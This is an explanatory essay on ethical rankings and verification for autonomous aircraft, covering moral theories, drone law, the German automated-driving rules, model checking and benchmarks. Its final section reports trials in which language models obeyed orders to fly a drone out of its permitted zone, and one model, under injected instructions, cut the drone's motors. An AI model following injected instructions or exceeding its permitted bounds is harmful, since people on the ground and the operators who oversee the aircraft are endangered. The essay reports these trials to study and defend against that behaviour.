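Ross, a British philosopher, argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not harming others. He called these duties prima facie, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. An outweighed duty still has some force. For example, an aircraft should break a farmer's fence to avoid hitting a person, but its operator still owes the farmer a new fence.

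Ross's theory supports soft constraints well but gives little support for a fixed ranking, because he thought people had to weigh conflicting duties case by case. He did consider the duty not to harm generally stricter than the duty to do good, but this does not rank hitting a person, hitting a sheep and breaking a fence, which are all harms. A defender of the ranking can reply that an aircraft has no judgement to exercise, so somebody must judge in advance, but this would justify any fixed ranking as much as this one.

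For utilitarians, who care about overall results, the best argument for the ranking is that it works as a rule of thumb. A person who dies usually loses more than a sheep does, including decades of plans and relationships, and a fence matters only because of what it does for people and animals. An agent with seconds to choose will therefore usually do the least harm by following the ranking. The objection is that a utilitarian would want the agent to abandon the ranking in some cases, such as when following it means killing three sheep to spare somebody a one in ten million risk of injury.

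Among deontologists, who judge acts by duties, Immanuel Kant gave the most direct argument for putting people above things. He held that a thing can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person has a dignity that nothing can replace. On this view, no number of runway lights outweighs a person. His argument helps less with animals because he based dignity on reason and thought that people had duties regarding animals but not to them. Ranking animals second requires a different argument, such as one based on their capacity to suffer. Deontology also gives little guidance when every available plan breaks a duty.

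### An aircraft case in which the theories disagree

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) turned utilitarianism, deontology and double effect (the doctrine about acts with both good and bad consequences) into formulas that classify each possible decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. They tested all three on an aircraft.

During a war, a drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed with civilians nearby. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

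| Model | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, people and goods not ranked | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, people ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how the model compares harms with benefits |

In the utilitarian model, one decision is preferable to another only if its good effects are better and its bad effects are less bad. The model cannot compare harm to civilians with a threat to a factory until somebody ranks people above goods. With that ranking, blocking the missile is preferable. An operator therefore can't cite this result to support putting people first, because the designers had to supply that ranking. They also acknowledge that the ranking applies regardless of the size of the harm, so a minor injury would outweigh the loss of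 any factory.

The deontological model classifies a decision only by whether it is good, neutral or bad in itself. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that both decisions were good, so both are acceptable under the model, and it gives the drone no reason to choose one over the other.

Under double effect, the decision itself must not be bad, a bad effect must not be the means to a good one, and the bad effects must be proportionate to the good ones. Blocking the missile fails the second condition because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Destroying the launcher meets that condition because harming the civilians does not help save the factory.

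Whether that harm is proportionate depends on which version of the model is used. In one version, each bad effect needs at least one good effect important enough to justify it. The decision passes, because the team assumed that saving the factory could justify harm to the civilians. In the other, each good effect must be important enough to justify at least one of the bad effects. The decision fails, because keeping the drone undamaged can't justify harming anybody. Strangely, the decision would pass this second version if saving the factory were the only benefit on the list, but adding another benefit makes it fail.

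The double-effect model forbids a drone from sacrificing itself to save people, but may allow it to let them be hurt to protect a factory. Bonnemains and colleagues question this result themselves, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger. Philosophers usually apply the doctrine of double effect to serious harms to people, such as killing, but the model applies it to every bad effect, including damage to a machine. If the rule against using a bad effect as a means covered only harm to people, it would no longer forbid the drone from blocking the missile.

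A civil aircraft could face the same problem. Suppose its brakes fail and it can avoid ground staff only by running into an empty hangar. The plan relies on damaging the hangar to stop the aircraft, so the model forbids it. If the aircraft could instead turn onto open grass, breaking a runway light on the way, the damage would be a side effect and the model could allow it. Few people would see a moral difference, since nobody gets hurt in either case.

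Double effect can also reject every option. In one version of the trolley problem, somebody can save five people only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The utilitarian model accepts the push and the deontological model rejects it. The double-effect model rejects both pushing him and doing nothing, so an aircraft using it in a comparable situation would have no plan.

Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that no single ethical theory is enough, and suggest that voting systems might help to combine the verdicts. An aircraft with seconds to act would then need a further rule for split votes. Applying the theories to the scenarios before the flight seems more practical. The operator can defend the ranking without choosing between the theories if they agree, and people have time to discuss the case and record their reasons if they don't.

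### What current law settles

The best argument for following the law is that it comes from a public process and applies to every operator, including those who would prefer a ranking that protected their own aircraft. But current drone rules mostly cover who controls the aircraft and how to keep the risk low. They rarely rank the possible harms when an accident is unavoidable.

The EU's main drone regulation, 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. EASA's guidance excludes from this definition periods when the pilot has lost the radio link or emergency procedures have taken over. An aircraft that loses its link and picks its own landing site may not legally count as autonomous, even though that is when it needs ethical constraints. For flights in the low-risk "open" category, the pilot must be able to keep control except when the link fails.

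In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones give the remote pilot final authority over the flight. The pilot may break the rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot must also make sure that an out-of-control drone poses no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property, a list that does not include animals. The FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight is still under review.

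Britain has come closest to asking who takes over the pilot's duties. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy*, published on 20 May 2026, found the existing framework for drones "on the whole fit for purpose" but said that some areas needed clarification or additional rules. Its recommendations aim to make remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft as safe as crewed ones. The Commission's project page lists reallocating pilot responsibilities for fully autonomous flights among the key recommendations. The Government now has to decide what to do with them.

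The consultation also raised the question of whether a self-flying aircraft should be allowed to depart from the rules of flight for safety reasons, according to Canadian Lawyer's *UK Law Commission targets flying taxis in latest legal reform proposal*. Soft constraints depend on the answer, because if the law gives this permission only to a human pilot, an aircraft that drops below 500 feet to avoid hitting somebody may act ethically and still break the law.

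A human pilot on the ground may not be able to make the decision in time. The New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones* (2026) reports that no specific British law prevents one pilot from controlling several aircraft. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* reports that the Law Commission decided against a fixed upper limit. A pilot watching ten drones is unlikely to compare two landing sites for one of them in the few seconds available. In practice, whoever wrote the ranking will have made the choice, even if the law holds the pilot responsible.

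### Germany's rules for automated cars

The closest official precedent for "people, then animals, then things" comes from road transport. In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, to write guidelines for automated driving. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, engineers, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules.

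Rule 7 gives human life top priority when an accident is unavoidable. It requires systems to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, as far as the technology allows. In the discussion after the rules, the commission adds that if no person is at risk, protecting "highly developed" animals should take priority over preventing simple, calculable property damage, because these animals are sentient. German law also gives animals a status of their own, although many property provisions still apply to them.

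The commission recognised the main objection to its own rule, which is that damage to property can injure people later, for instance if a tanker spills oil or a city's power grid collapses. It kept the rule anyway, because a simple rule that works in most cases was better than a complete one that no vehicle could yet follow. The words "simple" and "calculable" matter for an aircraft too, because they cover damage to a fence but not to a power line that supplies a hospital.

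The rules for choosing between people are much stricter. A system may not distinguish people by age, sex or physical condition, and it may not offset victims against one another. The commission cited a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court overturned a power to shoot down hijacked passenger aircraft. According to the commission, the court rejected sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments.

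Yet the commission also said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries could be justified. When the programmer writes the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so the program may be in everybody's interest. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the overall risk although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The argument holds only if the program reduces everyone's risk equally. The commission couldn't agree on cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved.

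Much of this transfers well to aircraft. The argument for putting human life first doesn't depend on the type of vehicle, and it is even simpler when nobody is aboard, because there is no passenger whose life the aircraft might have to sacrifice. The commission also says that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't, which supports ranking the operator's aircraft below a stranger's greenhouse. Finally, it demands that designers keep dilemmas from arising, which could mean planning routes that always keep an empty field within reach.

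The argument from equal risk applies less well to aircraft. Most people sometimes drive and sometimes cross the road, so a policy that reduces total road injuries is likely to help nearly everyone. A policy that steers failing aircraft away from towns reduces the expected number of deaths, but sends more aircraft towards farm workers. These workers don't benefit equally, and may never receive a delivery by drone. An operator can still defend the policy as the one that kills the fewest people, but not with the commission's reasoning.

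Aircraft also have fewer safe options in an emergency. The commission wanted a car to reach a "safe condition" by itself, which it can often do by stopping, but an aircraft in the air can't stop. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, contrasts cars, which can choose the least damaging crash, with aircraft, "where every collision is catastrophic". That claim is too broad for small drones, which can choose to hit a hedge instead of a pavement.

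The German precedent also does not justify ranking a collision with a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person on the grounds that more people may be aboard. That reasoning comes close to the offsetting of victims that the commission rejected.

The guidelines were recommendations to industry, as Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) explained. In 2021 Germany wrote part of them into its road traffic law, which requires autonomous vehicles to give human life the highest priority when different kinds of harm are unavoidable. The law does not cover aircraft, so an operator can cite it as a precedent but not as a legal duty.

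### What surveys can justify

Most surveys of this kind of dilemma concern cars. In the best known, the Moral Machine, visitors to a website choose between two outcomes of an accident. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of the questions, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can stay on course and kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or swerve into a barrier and kill the woman and two elderly people inside. The benchmark reports 492,921 participants from around the world.

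Awad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported in 2018 that participants most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The first preference supports the top of the ranking, but the experiment offers no evidence for putting animals above things, because participants never chose between killing an animal and damaging property.

Its design has other limits. Participants volunteered, so even half a million answers don't represent any country's population. The outcomes are certain, whereas an aircraft has to act on probabilities. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the website describes people by categories such as young or old and athletic or obese, which pushes visitors to choose on those grounds. They also cite an experiment in which people judged the same act differently depending on whether a human, a humanoid robot or a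 machine-like robot performed it. A survey about what pilots should do may therefore be a poor guide to what people want from a drone.

Other surveys suggest that the answers depend on how researchers ask the question. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) describes a study by Meder and colleagues, who added risk and uncertainty to the dilemmas. They analysed responses from 872 of 1,648 participants, as the rest dropped out or failed the entry conditions. When asked for a general rule, participants chose "never swerve" more often for autonomous cars than for human drivers. That preference is hard to apply to an aircraft running out of fuel, because it has no lane to stay in.

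People may also approve of a rule but not want it applied to themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) describes surveys of Americans recruited online for 25 cents each. According to *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), which summarises this research by Bonnefon and colleagues, respondents supported cars that sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would rather not travel in one and did not want a law requiring such sacrifices. An unmanned aircraft has no passengers, but a similar split could appear between people who live in town and people who live next to the emergency landing field.

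The case for following a majority is strongest when everybody bears the risk and no expert has a better claim to decide. People under a flight path can't avoid it as they might avoid a particular car, so they should have some say. Broad agreement across countries and methods is also evidence, though not proof, that a rule isn't just its author's prejudice.

But *What should AI see?* (2022) warns that programming machines with the moral intuitions of the majority may systematically discriminate against vulnerable groups. For example, if the results of the Moral Machine survey were enough to justify sparing people before animals, they would also justify sparing the young before the old, which the German rules prohibit. An operator who accepts the first result and rejects the second needs a reason that doesn't come from the survey.

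*What should AI see?* also discusses a comparison with medicine, where a doctor needs a patient's informed consent. An aircraft can't ask everybody below for consent, so public deliberation is the nearest substitute. People who hear the arguments and see examples can change their minds, but a 25-cent questionnaire gives them little reason to. Even after deliberation, their approval would not show that the list works as they expect, so somebody still has to check that.

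### Orders that would cause a collision

A person may also order the aircraft to do something its constraints forbid. Suppose an operator tells a survey drone to descend to 300 feet, but its sensors show a helicopter crossing at that height. Under one of Dubot's two sets of rules the drone would obey, and under the other it would refuse.

The drone refuses to descend under his full set, which ranks avoiding injury above obedience, but it descends into the helicopter's path under his simplified set, where obedience comes first.

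Dubot reversed the order because he thought the public might accept autonomous aircraft more readily in the near future if a human order could override any other decision. He saw the simplified set as a first step towards the full one. There is a reasonable case for putting human orders first. An operator may know something that the sensors have missed, and can answer for a mistake afterwards. Faulty software that can overrule people is also frightening, particularly when the technology is new.

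In this example, though, obedience causes the accident. Public acceptance might be lost if an investigation found that the drone had detected the helicopter and flown into it as instructed. Charisi and colleagues make the more general point that trust is not the same as ethics. Dubot's own paper also describes safety as aviation's highest priority, which "is not subject to trade-offs", but the simplified set makes such a trade-off.

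The full set can also fail. If the helicopter is a false echo and the operator wants the drone to descend because an air ambulance is approaching at its current height, refusing the order could cause a collision. The agent should therefore compare the risk of obeying with the risk of refusing. If there is time, it can report that it is unable to comply, explain why and propose another manoeuvre, such as a turn. If there isn't, it should choose the action least likely to hit anyone.

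Crewed aviation has faced this conflict. In July 2002 two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told one crew to descend while its collision-avoidance system told it to climb. The crew followed the controller and descended. The other crew also descended, following its own system, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International procedures now tell pilots to follow the system if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. This is a strong precedent for the full set, at least where both aircraft carry reliable equipment that coordinates their manoeuvres.

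People can keep ultimate control without being able to order a collision, because a separate flight termination device works whatever the agent decides.

Some orders are harder to judge because every option may injure somebody. In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) modelled a failing drone whose operator chooses to crash it on a village to spare relatives at an outpost. The agent's goal is to minimise civilian casualties, so it chooses the outpost. In one version, the agent has authority over the drone until the operator takes that authority back and crashes the drone into the village.

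Dubot's simplified set would allow this. His full set gives no clear answer, because choosing either site breaks the rule against injury and the exception for orders doesn't compare the number of victims. A policy with ranks for expected deaths would let the agent refuse. The agent should refuse, since the operator's reason is private and the villagers have no grounds to accept it.

The German commission defended people's freedom to overrule a machine, even unreasonably, and denied that safety always comes before freedom. But it was discussing drivers who might want to drive faster than advised. A drone operator on the ground takes no physical risk, so personal freedom is a much weaker reason to let them override a safety constraint.

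### Who approves the policy and who answers for it

Charisi and colleagues name three groups that could set ethical requirements. Regulators or standards bodies can set the minimum, designers can add stricter requirements, and users can add their own preferences. For an aircraft, the user is the operator. The three groups therefore leave out the people it flies over, who have the most to lose from a bad ranking and have no contract with anyone who writes it.

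For that reason, the operator should not approve its own ranking. A regulator should approve the general ranking of people, animals and things, and the limits on human orders. The operator can then propose specific constraints for its routes and aircraft, since it knows where the greenhouses and seabird colonies are. The regulator should review those too, after hearing from people along the routes, and should look especially closely at any change that moves the operator's aircraft up the ranking.

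Germany's commission wanted guidance on programming automated vehicles to be public and reviewed by an independent body, but Dennis and colleagues designed their agent so that an operator could keep its ranking private from the planner. The two can be combined if the regulator sees the full ranking and the public sees at least the general order. People who bear the risk have a stronger claim to know the rules than an operator has to hide them, even though somebody might exploit a published ranking.

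Responsibility for an accident should depend on what went wrong. Under the German rules, accountability moves from the driver to the manufacturers and operators, and to the bodies that make policy and legal decisions. By the same principle, an aircraft's manufacturer would answer for an agent that misapplied the ranking, and its operator would answer for a school missing from the map. If the agent correctly applied a bad ranking, the operator that proposed it and the regulator that approved it should both have to explain their decisions.

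The commission compared automated vehicles with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable provided it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. For an aircraft, that would include correcting a known fault in models already in service.

When a person overrides the agent, whoever has authority should be accountable, as in the model of Boissier and colleagues. An operator who takes control and crashes the aircraft into the village is accountable for that choice. Their model also records which party's reasoning went against a shared value, even if the other party's decision prevailed. An aircraft's log should record this too, along with the order, the agent's objection and who had control at each moment. Without such a log, an operator could blame the agent for a crash it tried to prevent.

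## Checking the list and the agent that follows it

A regulator who has approved a ranking still doesn't know how the aircraft will behave, because the program may contain a mistake or the ranking may lead to a choice that nobody wanted. Dennis and Fisher separate verification, which checks whether the agent follows its policy, from validation, which checks whether the policy gives the intended answer in particular cases. An agent with its ranks entered in reverse could pass verification but fail validation.

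### Model checking the 2013 agent

A model checker covers every situation its model allows, while an ordinary test covers only a few, and if a property fails, the checker produces an example of the failure. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a checker that works on the agent program itself, so nobody has to write a separate description of the agent and risk getting it wrong.

The checker could not inspect the agent's ethical reasoning directly, so the team made the agent store extra beliefs about which plans it could use, which it had already tried, and which constraints each plan risked breaking. They also added a rule, *others_violate*(*L*), which is true if every untried plan breaks at least one constraint in the list *L*.

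They then checked the scenario in which an intruder approaches head-on. In the model the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each of the emergency plans (turning left, returning to base and landing) could succeed or fail. One of the properties they proved is

□(B *concern*(*φ*₄) → B *others_violate*([*φ*₄]))

The box means "always", B means "the agent believes", and *φ*₄ is the constraint against colliding with an aircraft. Whenever the agent selects a plan it believes risks such a collision, it also believes that every plan it hasn't tried carries the same risk. An agent that returned to base before trying the left turn would fail this check, because the annotation for the left turn lists only the turn-right rule.

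The team proved three more properties of the same form, one for each of the other constraints. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states of the model.

These four properties do not establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. An agent that tried the emergency landing before returning to base would satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the properties do not cover the emergency landing's extra danger to objects on the ground. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the best plan.

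### What the proof takes for granted

The property above concerns only the agent's beliefs, so if the sensor misses the intruder, the agent keeps cruising and the property still holds. The proof also assumes that the hand-written annotations are correct, that the agent is in a single known context, and that its ordinary plans are lawful.

The proof covers only one scenario, so it would not have detected the reversed ranks in the printed program for the brake failure. Even a proof for the brake failure could miss them if an engineer copied the order of the constraints from the program into the properties. The properties should come from the approved policy and preferably be written by somebody who hasn't read the code.

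Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary. They were unhappy about adding beliefs only for the checker, since these could affect how the program runs, and they left open how well the method scales to larger problems.

### What the later work added

Dennis's slides show how the team supported the broader claim about the agent's choices that Dennis and colleagues made in 2016. The team varied whether plans succeed and two other things.

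One check represented each plan only by an annotation listing the constraints it broke, so the result doesn't depend on any particular scenario. The checker tested every combination of broken constraints and confirmed that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. With four constraints, there are 16 possible annotations for each plan and 4,096 ways to annotate three plans.

The other check kept the plans and their annotations fixed but varied which plans were available. Dennis and Fisher describe it for the low-fuel case, where there are four possible landing sites and therefore 15 combinations with at least one site in reach. With the 2013 ranks, and an empty field that breaks nothing, the expected choices are:

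| Sites in reach | Combinations | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| Road, but no empty field | 4 | Road |
| Field with power lines, but no road or empty field | 2 | Field with power lines |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |

A person can fill in the last column without knowing any of the ranks, which makes this a modest form of validation as well.

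Verification alone can't show that an agent's ethical rules match people's values. Dennis and Fisher recall verifying a robot that used Asimov's laws to compare tasks. They proved that the robot broke the third law, on protecting itself, only when every other task broke the first or second. They stress that the proof did not show whether Asimov's laws matched anybody's values.

Another approach removes unethical actions before the checker starts. Ghosh and Smith, in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, modelled an unmanned aircraft taxiing past obstacles to take off. An algorithm deletes the steps they labelled as forbidden. The checker then answers queries such as whether the aircraft can eventually take off. Six queries took 41 to 102 milliseconds each with 3 obstacles, and 52 to 116 milliseconds with 40.

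Those times are short, but this kind of query shows only that some route to take-off exists. When the next step is forbidden, the modelled aircraft stays where it is, which does not help if its brakes have failed.

### The house that would not evacuate

The smart-home controller that kept people inside a burning house applied its ethical theory correctly. Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the model with enough detail to trace the failure.

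It is night and there is a fire. The controller can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can see if the lights are on or it is day. They leave if the controller attempts an evacuation and they can see, and leaving makes them safe. With the lights scored at −1 and safety at +10, the totals are:

| Action | Result | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | People stay in the house | 0 |
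| Lights only | People can see but stay | −1 |
| Evacuation only | People can't see their way out | 0 |
| Both | People leave safely | +9 |

The controller must reject the plan to do both, although anyone reading this table would expect it to choose that plan. Double effect forbids a bad consequence from causing a good one. To find causes, the program changes one fact and checks whether another changes with it. With the lights off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. The lights therefore cause the safety, and their negative score makes them a bad consequence. The other three options fail because the principle also requires a total above zero.

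The rule about causes depends only on whether a score is negative, so even a penalty of −0.001 would have blocked the evacuation.

Asking the residents for approval would not have revealed the problem, because the scores were a fair record of what they valued. The problem was how the theory combined the scores, and the designers missed it because they had not fully understood the theory's conditions. The team that developed the original system could not agree on how to fix the example.

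Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on. The cost of electricity doesn't help anyone escape, so the negative score would no longer belong to a cause of safety. This repair isn't enough for the model as printed, because another condition requires at least one intended consequence with a positive score. The model lists "people leave the house" and "the lights are on" as intended, but not "people are safe". The full program may not have this fault, and rerunning the fire scenario after the repair would show whether it does.

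The problem with the lights also disappears during the day, so a tester who tried only a daytime fire would miss it. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house would always evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day or other background facts.

### Scenario tests for an aircraft

An aircraft's policy needs tests like the fire, in which the right answer is clear and the tester varies everything that should not affect it. These eight cover the faults most likely to arise from the kind of list described in earlier sections:

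| Situation | Expected choice | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An empty field is in reach, along with worse sites | The empty field | A constraint so broad that it covers harmless plans |
| The only way to miss a person is to drop below 500 feet | Drop below 500 feet | A minor rule that acts as a veto |
| The brakes fail, and the aircraft will hit a manned aircraft unless it turns and bends its own wing | Turn | Reversed ranks, or no annotation for doing nothing |
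| One plan breaks four minor constraints and another hits a person | The four minor breaches | A program that counts breaches without ranking them |
| A ditch would damage only the aircraft, and the other route would break a stranger's greenhouse | The ditch | Concrete ranks that contradict the general order |
| One site means almost certain death for three sheep, and the other a one in ten million chance of injuring a person | The tiny risk to the person | No threshold or bands for risk |
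| The camera has confirmed one field as clear and has not examined another | The confirmed field | A program that treats "unknown" as "empty" |
| The operator orders a descent into the path of a helicopter | Refuse and propose another manoeuvre | Obedience ranked above safety |

The tester should repeat each case by day and by night, in every flight phase where it could occur, and with the plans in a different order.

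Night deserves particular attention because the camera may be unable to confirm that any unlit field is clear. If the policy ranks landing at an unconfirmed site as worse than blocking a road, the aircraft will then pass over a dozen empty fields to land on a lit street. Both entries look sensible on their own, as the scores for the smart home did.

People along the route should help write the expected answers before anyone runs the program. If they can't agree on a case, it can't be a pass-or-fail test, but the regulator should still see the aircraft's choice and the disagreement.

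Some requirements apply to every scenario. Dennis calls these sanity checks and gives overriding safety concerns and legal constraints as examples. For an aircraft, one such check could be that the agent never selects a plan annotated "hits a person" when it has a plan without that annotation. A model checker can test this with anonymous plans.

Developers can also use scenarios to calculate probabilities. The team studied a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. They proved that the person stays safe if the robot can find a safe path to them whenever it believes they are in danger. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely a fall was. A developer could similarly use the camera's measured error rate to estimate how often an aircraft would land on somebody.

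The operator should rerun the whole set of tests after any change to the list. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could run such tests itself, checking those values against standard scenarios and reporting any conflict.

### Teams of people and drones

Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, extended model checking to the people who share control. Their model of a disaster search has 11 agents: three drones, five human commanders, two planning programs and the environment. The model has about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, and the model checker MCMAS tested 31 formulae on it in 9.521 seconds.

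That is far more than 54 states, in less time, but the figures aren't comparable because AJPF checks the program itself. MCMAS checks a design written in its own modelling language, so a programmer could still introduce mistakes when turning the design into software.

Some of the formulae concern who controls the drone. A commander can take over manually unless the drone is avoiding an emergency or its battery is low. This prevents a change of pilot during a manoeuvre, but it also stops the commander from taking over when the drone may have to choose where to come down.

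Other formulae cover a failing drone that can crash only into a hangar holding the team's critical equipment or into a public car park. The drone asks its commander for permission to hit the hangar. If the commander refuses, it hits the car park. The checker can confirm that the drone behaves this way, but the policy is hard to defend because it lets a team save its equipment by endangering strangers' cars and anyone in them.

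The model also includes a drone that loses contact with its base. The drone can wait, crash in an empty field, or hit infrastructure, another aircraft, animals or people. An engineer scores each outcome, guided by a code of conduct or safety regulations. Under a utilitarian rule the drone chooses the outcome with the highest score, and under a do-no-harm rule it may choose only outcomes that score zero or more. The formulae show that the drone derives the permitted actions correctly from the scores. The engineer judges whether the scores are right and whether the drone has resolved the dilemma. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger measure is needed.

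They also point out that agents in MCMAS can observe one another's actions instantly, and say they use this feature selectively. Instant observation is a doubtful assumption when contact is lost. One formula requires the commander to stop a second drone in the next step, but a real commander might take a minute to notice the silence.

### A benchmark for a simulated quadrotor

Model checking needs a program with a manageable number of states. A benchmark can test a drone whose behaviour is too complicated for model checking, but only in the situations the benchmark includes. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) presents such a benchmark and applies it to a simulated quadrotor whose military task is to search an area for objects such as a mobile radar and report them.

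The benchmark starts from the US defence department's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The team divided these into 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and finally 135 observables, which a program can measure in the simulation. One observable is whether the drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames in which it should be visible.

Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on factors such as fog, rain and altitude. The easiest factor sets the difficulty, so a drone earns little credit for finding a vehicle in thick fog if it was flying very low. The benchmark also reports a confidence figure, the share of observables the drone achieved.

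The score and the confidence figure should be read together, because a drone can score higher by failing an observable. If a drone achieves three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, its score is the lowest of these, 30, with 100 per cent confidence. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50, the lowest remaining difficulty, but its confidence falls to 67 per cent.

Diller and colleagues tested the drone in 215 configurations, varying factors such as the concealment of objects and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone was good at detecting objects, telling civilians from enemy personnel and completing its mission, but poor at holding back from marking targets near civilians, even in easy conditions. The team concluded that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

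The drone recognised bystanders but did not act on the information. This is not very surprising, because its conditions for engaging a target concerned the quality of its detections and did not mention bystanders. For anyone writing constraints, the result shows that detecting bystanders does not protect them unless a constraint uses that information.

The benchmark has so far tested one agent in one defence application. According to the benchmark's paper, breaking principles down into observables takes a lot of work and needs experts in both robotics and the field of use. Simulation also can't measure some things, such as whether a physical kill switch works. The difficulty rating covers bad weather and crowded scenes but not whether the harms conflict, so a high score would be little evidence of how a civil aircraft chooses between a road and a field of sheep.

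### When a language model writes the plans

The 2013 agent chose among plans that its programmers had written. A language model can write a new plan for every flight, and nobody can examine all of them beforehand. The check with anonymous plans is still valid, because it covers every combination of annotations regardless of who wrote the plans, but the annotations become harder to trust. In the 2013 design the planner annotates its own plans, so a language model that overlooked a person would leave that person out of the annotation too. A separate program should therefore annotate the plans.

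That program needs explicit rules. *VASO* (2026) gives some for a drone that uses PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually", they include:

- G(*max_altitude* < 10)
- G(*velocity_change* ≤ 1)
- G(*linear_velocity* ≤ 1)
- F(*linear_velocity* = 0 and *altitude* = 0)

Under its four rules, the drone must stay low, change speed gently, fly slowly and end up at rest on the ground. A ground robot in the same work must stop after it observes people. None of the drone's rules mentions people, so a plan to descend slowly onto a group of them would satisfy all four.

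Writing rules in logic takes expertise, so some researchers would rather let a program read them in ordinary language. In *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether a plan obeys a rule and gives its reasons. A small additional network, trained on examples labelled by a model checker, then estimates whether that judgement is correct. The team reports over 90 per cent accuracy in four domains, including aerial navigation.

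Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the language model's judgement agrees with the model checker's, so a plan that breaks the rule counts as safe if the language model correctly classifies it as a violation. The method also gives a probability that the judgement is right, but that probability depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and emergencies often won't. The method could help to screen out bad plans before a flight, but an error rate of even a few per cent is too high for the only check on whether a landing site has people in it.

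Checking what the user wanted is different from checking what the aircraft may do. *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns missions in precision agriculture, separates planning from a formal check that the mission matches the user's intent. The separation is sensible, but a mission could pass this check and still endanger people on a footpath beside the field, because a farmer who asks for a quick survey may not have thought about them.

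*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes a system that first checks code written by a language model for errors, commands that don't exist and missing parts of the mission. It then runs the code in a simulator and checks the flight path for collisions, wrong heights and unsearched areas. If the code fails either check, the language model receives an explanation and tries again, up to three times.

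Checking both the code and the flight raised the number of successful runs on missions such as searching and tracking from 17 out of 50 to 44, or 88 per cent. Checking only the code gave a success rate of 44 per cent and checking only the flight gave 56 per cent, so each check catches failures that the other misses. But 6 of the 50 runs still failed, and Astu and colleagues say that passing the checks provides no formal guarantee of safety.

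By default, the same model, OpenAI's o3-mini, writes the programs and judges them, so it may miss its own mistakes. For the search and tracking missions, it checks for collisions by reading a written description of the obstacles and a list of the drone's positions. Calculating collisions with ordinary geometry would be more reliable. Newer models may make fewer errors, but using one model for both jobs would still carry the risk of shared mistakes.

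Repeated simulation takes time, which an aircraft low on fuel may not have. Restricting what the language model can write helps. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a system called TypeFly, in which the model writes plans in a small language with commands such as "take off", "move" and "rotate". This cuts the time to write a plan to less than half a second and gives a checker fewer commands to handle. The operator should also load landing plans that have already passed every check, so that the agent can choose one if the model's plans arrive too late or fail.

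Hard constraints should not depend on the language model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) reports 110 simulated trials in which language models received orders to fly a drone out of its permitted zone. The models declined in 48 trials and sent the command in the other 62. A separate geofence, which is a boundary enforced by ordinary software, blocked the command every time.

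A barrier of this kind stops only what its designers anticipated. In another test, which used injected instructions, Grok-4.20 shut down the drone's motors in all ten trials with its reasoning switched off. It refused every time with reasoning switched on, though this single comparison is little evidence about reasoning in general. The geofence could not have prevented those crashes, because a drone that loses its motors can fall without crossing the boundary.
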